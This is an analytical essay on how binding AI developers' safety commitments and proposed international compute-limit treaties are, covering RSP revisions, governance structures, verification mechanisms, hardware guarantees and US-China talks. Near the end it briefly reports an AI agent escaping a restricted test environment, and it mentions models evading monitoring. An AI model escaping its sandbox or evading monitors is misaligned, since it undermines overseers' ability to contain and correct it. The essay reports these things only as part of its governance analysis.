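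Events in November 2026 show how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a condition applies. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated research, which roughly means that AI has helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition twice since February. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company published a document dated 9 November stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic will "imminently" have a highly capable model, and so whether half of the condition for being in the lead is satisfied.

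METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did not settle a similar question even with access to Anthropic's unpublished evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The appendix requires similar judgements about competitors, whose unreleased models Anthropic cannot inspect. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. An independent body with access to every leading developer could decide whether one does, but none has that job.

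### Was the pause ever a commitment?

Many people considered version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy a broken promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Some critics cite their own career choices, and some recall employees assuring them that the policy was binding on the company. Critics also argue that a company has not committed to pausing at a threshold if it can rewrite the policy when it gets there.

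Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not back out of. METR, which helped devise such policies in 2023, had also suggested from the beginning that companies include an exception for cases where rivals were careless.

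The documents support Karnofsky's point about revision but only partly support his point about the exception. Anyone who read the 2023 policy could see that the board could change it. But the policy's exception was for emergencies such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and a reader in 2023 had little reason to expect that it would also apply to an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. The broader exception came later, in a footnote. People who relied on the original wording had a reasonable complaint, though they would have been wise to ask what Anthropic would lose by changing its mind.

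Karnofsky also argues that the promise to pause was harming safety work. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. A stricter promise therefore makes the company's own monitoring less reliable. The earlier models left out this drawback of irreversibility because in them the inspector and the promiser are different people. It is also a reason to have someone outside the company do the measuring, and critics could fairly reply that Anthropic removed the required pause instead of the conflict of interest.

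Defenders also argue that a pause by one company would mostly help less careful ones. In the hold-or-race game, a state that holds alone gets 0, so it is sensible not to promise to hold unconditionally. Karnofsky thinks some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, in which case no promise from Anthropic could persuade them to hold too. But the 2025 policy did not require Anthropic to hold regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and used the policy's escape clause if a careless competitor caught up.

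Williams and Freund considered that option but objected that it would tempt Anthropic to claim its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. The same temptation exists under version 3.0, although the company now needs the trust's approval if that argument is important to its case. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to think it was better to be honest than to retain a promise the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If its rivals doubted it too, the old promise did little to slow them down, and Anthropic lost less credibility by dropping it than it seemed to.

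Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many different teams at Anthropic to build level 3 protections against misuse, and thinks the company would not have achieved them without something similar. He describes the motive as the embarrassment of falling short of a public standard. He is an insider defending his own work, but his account is plausible and the protections exist. Embarrassment was apparently enough to make Anthropic accept a moderate burden. The company withdrew its promise to pause, which could have been a far greater burden, before anyone could see whether embarrassment would make it keep that promise too.

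### Giving someone else a veto

A promise is harder to withdraw if someone else must consent. A few companies have given outsiders that kind of power, but mostly over who runs the company rather than specific safety rules.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Delaware law lets its directors weigh the company's public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. They may therefore slow down at the expense of profit, but nothing forces them to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make that choice more likely. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold special shares that let them elect directors. Their power has grown in stages, from electing one director out of five to electing a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

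It is less clear who could take this power away. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's founding document, concludes, to its writer's surprise, that Anthropic cannot disempower the trust while the special shares exist, and that only the trust can give them up. The analysis predates the company's plans to sell shares to the public.

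After Anthropic's planned share sale, a company controlled by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, though it will not elect the trust's directors, according to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If stockholders can still override the trustees after the sale, they will probably need the founders' support. That would protect the trust from ordinary investors, but less so from the founders.

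The trust also has limited power over the safety policy. The board must still consult it about changes but doesn't need its consent, so trustees who opposed a change could block it only by persuading or replacing directors. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. A simple further step would be to require the trust's consent, or six months' notice, for any weakening of the policy. This would barely restrict Anthropic unless it wanted to weaken the policy.

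In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies, and the charter doesn't require anyone outside the organisation to consent to changes in the text.

Control by a nonprofit board was supposed to be a stronger safeguard at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they tried to impose a long pause on employees who own shares.

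The nonprofit's legal status was harder to change than its board. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because the law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In the restructuring that October, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, but OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI needed permission from outside officials and got part of what it wanted after ten months of negotiation. Anthropic had also made public promises about its mission, but it could replace its safety policy in a day because it needed no such permission.

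Safety policies are also starting to gain some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

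### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

During 2026, people in the AI industry increasingly asked for restraint that would apply to everyone. What they would lose by backing out is similar in every row of the table except the last.

| Date | Statement | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic would expect to slow down if others verifiably did | Embarrassment, and only if others met the condition |
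| July | Employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* | None for the companies, which had promised nothing |
| September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and other company leaders backed the call | Embarrassment |
| 29 September | Voluntary White House accord | Reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill |
| November | Amodei proposed legislation | None unless it becomes law, then whatever penalties the law sets |

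Anthropic's June statement is closest to the kind of commitment the models support, because it makes restraint conditional on something that others can verify. But Anthropic said only that it expected to slow down, which is weaker than a promise, and it did not hand over a deposit or let anyone else decide when the condition was met. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July addressed that gap by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Their own leverage could be considerable, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023, but they did not threaten to use it.

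Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all joined the September call for a joint slowdown. If they all preferred that to winning the race, talking might have been enough, as it is in the version of the game where nobody gains by racing alone. Yet Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. This broke no promise, since a call for everyone to slow down doesn't oblige anyone to go first. For the same reason, rivals could learn little from the call about what Anthropic would do. The White House accord at the end of September was voluntary, so companies had no legal duty to stay in it.

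Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law, which companies could not cancel by themselves as they can their own promises. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

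That suspicion is reasonable, since a company may benefit from the regulation it asks for, but the rule can still bind it. The more serious limitation is that an American law could not restrain developers in other countries, and a later Congress could repeal it. Advocating the law also requires little of Anthropic for now. Its support would be more informative if it accepted some of the same duties in advance, under a contract that took effect once its main rivals signed. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on their own limits, perhaps measured by how well a model predicts text.

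### How much three years can show

The record covers about a dozen companies, too few for statistics, and their decisions were not independent. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and all faced the same investors and political climate. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's had a similar exception. This similarity may show how strong competition is, or only that the two companies read each other's policies.

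We cannot tell what would have happened if Anthropic had made its 2023 policy harder to change. It might have paused, broken the policy, or never published it, in which case other companies might have had no framework to copy. It is also uncertain how much dropping its commitment to pause hurt Anthropic's reputation. The company lost the trust of some people who had followed the policy closely, but less than nine months after dropping the commitment, it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

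There is better evidence for the narrower claim that when Anthropic alone could change a safety promise, it repeatedly did so before the promise became burdensome. Its commitments may soon be tested again, because its policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. Anthropic will decide whether a model is highly capable, but the trust must approve the reviewers, who can publish their disagreements.

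## Designs for AI limits that can be checked and are slow to undo

Anthropic could drop its pause promise in a day because it needed nobody else's consent and still had all its chips and staff. People who draft AI treaties therefore try to limit things that other countries can count and that take a long time to rebuild.

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt, partly modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers offer a fuller draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades.

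The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new run of that size would be banned. People could still use existing models.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would need four years to reach the cap, so a hidden cluster of that size would pose little threat at first. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

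### How fast each limit could be undone

Breakout time is the practical measure of how irreversible these limits are, and it differs greatly between them.

How long it would take to undo a cap on training depends on how much hardware has to be replaced. A country that kept 100,000 H100s to run existing models could use them to pass the cap in under six hours. A run a thousand times larger than the cap would take about eight months on those chips, or a little over three weeks on a million. If the country had scrapped its data centres but could still get chips, it would first have to build new data centres. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is twelve months. If the parties also scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, according to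 Scher and colleagues.

Their draft instead leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement to make up for the short breakout time.

Governments could also put electronic locks on chips. If a country's own government holds the keys, it can lift the restriction in minutes. If a rival must also approve, the country has to persuade the rival, break the lock or replace the chips.

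A government can lift a research ban overnight, but it can't undo a discovery made despite the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

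Knowledge can fade if nobody uses it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on skills that exist only in designers' heads, and that the world could lose those skills if the designers stopped work. Knowledge of AI is less likely to fade this way, because so much of it is in code that anyone can copy.

### Checking for a large training run

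*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments that distrust each other could check that neither is training a large model.

1. Each country declares its AI chips. Inspectors visit, count them and install cameras to make sure they stay where they are. Officials also track new chips from the factory, which is easier than searching for secret data centres because the supply chain is narrow.
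2. Inspectors set aside sites that have the wrong kind of chip or too few. They can't set aside many, because a cheat could link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each and train one model across all of them.
3. Each remaining data centre keeps a log of what its chips do.
4. Inspectors test the log. They can repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both countries trust and see whether the results match. They can also restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly with one another but have only a slow link to the outside. That would be enough to send text to users, but not to pass on the updates that chips share when they train a model together.
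5. Inspectors add up the chip time they could not account for. If it is too little for a banned run, the site passes.

The last step is much harder with a low cap. At half speed, H100 chips need about 560,000 chip-hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 100,000 of these chips supplies 72 million chip-hours a month, so a cheat could hide a banned run in less than 1% of the site's monthly work. Under a cap of 10²⁶, a banned run would take up at least 78% of that work, and inspectors could rule one out while leaving a good deal of the work unexplained. The draft treaty's cap is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but logs alone won't be enough, and enforcement would have to depend heavily on physical measures such as slow links.

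### Chips that enforce the rules

Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working when someone breaks the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and protecting both with a secure enclosure. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for inspectors, or control which other chips it can work with. The enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

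Rivals would first need a design they all trusted. They could adapt existing security chips, but companies design those for lower stakes and usually in a hurry. They could design a new one together and make each side justify every choice, so nobody could slip in a hidden weakness. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results.

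The parties would then have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping representatives of each bloc on site and assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct compromised devices to a particular buyer. Laboratories would also examine about one device in a thousand in detail. If a government inserted 1,000 compromised devices, the laboratories would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 devices, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at protecting a ban on large training runs, which takes many chips to break, than at preventing the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

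Such locks could make an agreement hard for one party to leave but easy for all parties to end together. In one arrangement Finke mentions, signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. But a government might withhold its key in an unrelated dispute and shut down a rival's hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline set of rules to serve as a fallback and a "bill of rights". A baseline that kept ordinary services running would make the locks easier to accept.

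Only some of these tools exist.

| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Possible now, if governments allow access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible now, with long precedent |
| Secure computing features on current AI chips | On sale, but perhaps not secure against a determined government |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
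| A data centre that both sides trust | Not built |
| Hardware guarantees | Only proposed, though engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied still needed years of research. They also pointed out that inspectors with more physical access can often manage without the missing technology.

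### Keeping a cheat's lead small

Inspections can make a deal stable without catching every breach immediately. Suppose two countries have dismantled similar data centres and one secretly starts to rebuild. If the other finds out after two months and starts rebuilding too, the cheat is two months ahead, whether rebuilding takes four months or four years. A limit that is slow to undo still helps, because construction is easier to spot than a change of software and because other countries have time to try diplomacy before they rebuild.

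In the repeated hold-or-race game, two patient states needed no added penalty to keep the deal as long as a lone racer's chance of winning for good stayed below about 44%. If this chance rises steadily with the racer's lead and reaches certainty at 12 months, the deal is stable when inspections keep the lead to five months or less. But if the cheat can rebuild four months faster than its rival, inspectors have to discover the breach within about five weeks. The parties should therefore be able to rebuild at roughly the same speed, a condition the leading country will dislike.

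Aarne and Petrie's own model, which also simplifies the choices to all or nothing, suggests that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. These results depend on cheating being hard to hide. If research keeps reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model, a cheater will eventually be able to train one in a building that nobody would think to inspect.

### When the limits should end

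None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions under which its purpose is complete and all its limits end. Finke considers which conditions should allow the parties to an AI agreement to raise the cap on compute, and judges them by four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy (whether the condition reflects the real level of danger), sovereignty (whether a state can still get out if it changes its mind), verifiability and precedent.

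| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all parties must consent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
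| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify but has nothing to do with the danger, and companies could spend the wait preparing to advance quickly once the limits end. If the limits instead end after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident.

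Finke considers preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, the most accurate condition, but a test of it might be too easy to pass. Finke describes a trial in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from an AI system. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

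Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits at once and having a new organisation work out during the first five years when to relax them. Governments protected the ozone layer in the opposite order, committing to research in 1985 and to binding limits in 1987. Under Finke's plan, the parties would have to agree to the organisation's conditions for relaxing the limits. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and then refuse to extend the agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead keep the limits until, for example, safety researchers had a years-long record of success, so a deadlock would leave the limits in force.

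Finke's four-month notice period is meant to release members from the limits by the time an outsider that has just bought enough chips can finish its data centre. But members also need time to prepare. If they have dismantled their own data centres and can't start rebuilding until the notice expires, they will finish four months after the outsider even if they build just as fast. The agreement could solve this by letting a departing member build during the notice period but not train.

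Finke argues for leaving out the right to withdraw when no outsider could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as one reason. That treaty is an odd precedent because any party could end it on two years' notice after a minimum term, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

### What inspection gives away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections can reveal more than whether a country is complying. Inspections have to reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that they endanger the other, and often no level of inspection does both. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence agencies used United Nations inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces, so Iraq had reason to fear inspectors even where it had no weapons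 to hide.

AI inspectors would learn where a country's data centres are and how it protects them, which would help saboteurs. They might also learn how to build better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the same problem between companies. Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A trusted inspectorate could work the same way, but a rival government would have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

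Some of the tools described above would reveal much less. Inspectors could check for slow links between chips without seeing any code, and hardware guarantees could confirm what a chip was doing without disclosing the details. But the methods governments could use now rely mostly on physical access, and several methods that would best protect secrets are not ready.

A 2026 article in *War on the Rocks* argued that the problems of verifying AI agreements make one another worse. For example, as training gets cheaper, inspectors could have to visit smaller sites, which would expose more secrets. Governments would then restrict access, and inspectors would become less certain of what they find.

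Dodge and Hochberg's outright rejection of AI arms control seems too strong. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why agreements are rare without showing that they are impossible, and inspections only have to limit a cheating country's lead to a few months. But if even the inspectors' access needed for this would leave a country open to sabotage, no careful government will grant it until better tools exist.

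### Trade as a penalty

The legal scholar Peter Salib has proposed backing an AI deal with trade pressure. Other countries would penalize a party that backed out, so the parties would not have to destroy anything to make their promises credible. Those countries could also lift the penalty quickly if the accused party had a good explanation.

The United States and China can hurt each other through trade. In April 2025 they raised their tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, and about a month later they agreed to cut them sharply. That episode also shows why threatening to cut off trade is a weak deterrent, because a government that does so harms its own companies and voters and will want to stop. Both countries also use tariffs in many other disputes, and a country that expects new tariffs whatever it does about AI has less reason to comply.

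Trade pressure works best while a country that cheats still needs imported chips and equipment. The penalty may stop mattering if that country wins the race to advanced AI. Finke notes that countries with advanced AI may or may not still gain much from trading with those without it. The penalty also requires someone to detect the breach. Salib's proposal could therefore replace some of the physical dismantling in an agreement, but it would not replace any of the inspection.

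### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Compute is an imperfect measure of what governments want to limit. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some uses of compute improve a model much more than others, and that models can also improve after training when people give them tools. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would cap only the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Because companies would have reason to relabel such work, the definition tends to include doubtful activities. A cap on all of a company's compute would be harder to evade but would leave less for safety research.

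In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10. Better models score lower, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

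Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did say that it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of a restricted test environment, and that this had set it back against its competitors.

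Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but thought that perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress has come from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would stop the weaker model first.

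Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game, because a developer could adjust its training at almost no cost so that the perplexity score looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on the first stage would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

A perplexity limit would also be very easy to undo, because a company that stopped at the limit would keep its chips, data and staff. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. If they did, breakout time might shrink as the pause went on. The limit could help companies that sincerely want to slow down together but would do little to restrain one that wanted to cheat.

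Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear. But METR found the speed-up hard to interpret even with access to Anthropic's confidential data, and an inspector in a rival country would find it harder.

### What the United States and China have agreed

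At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while China said "in" November.

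The incident channel could be useful even without limits on AI. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other without orders, the first government could use the channel to explain before the second retaliated. But the two governments promised only to talk. The announced terms include no training caps, chip counts, inspections or penalties, so either side could abandon the dialogue and lose very little.

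Talks of this kind could still lead to something stronger. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe may arise even at that stage. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the talks for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing has the same reason to learn what it can about the United States while revealing little about itself.
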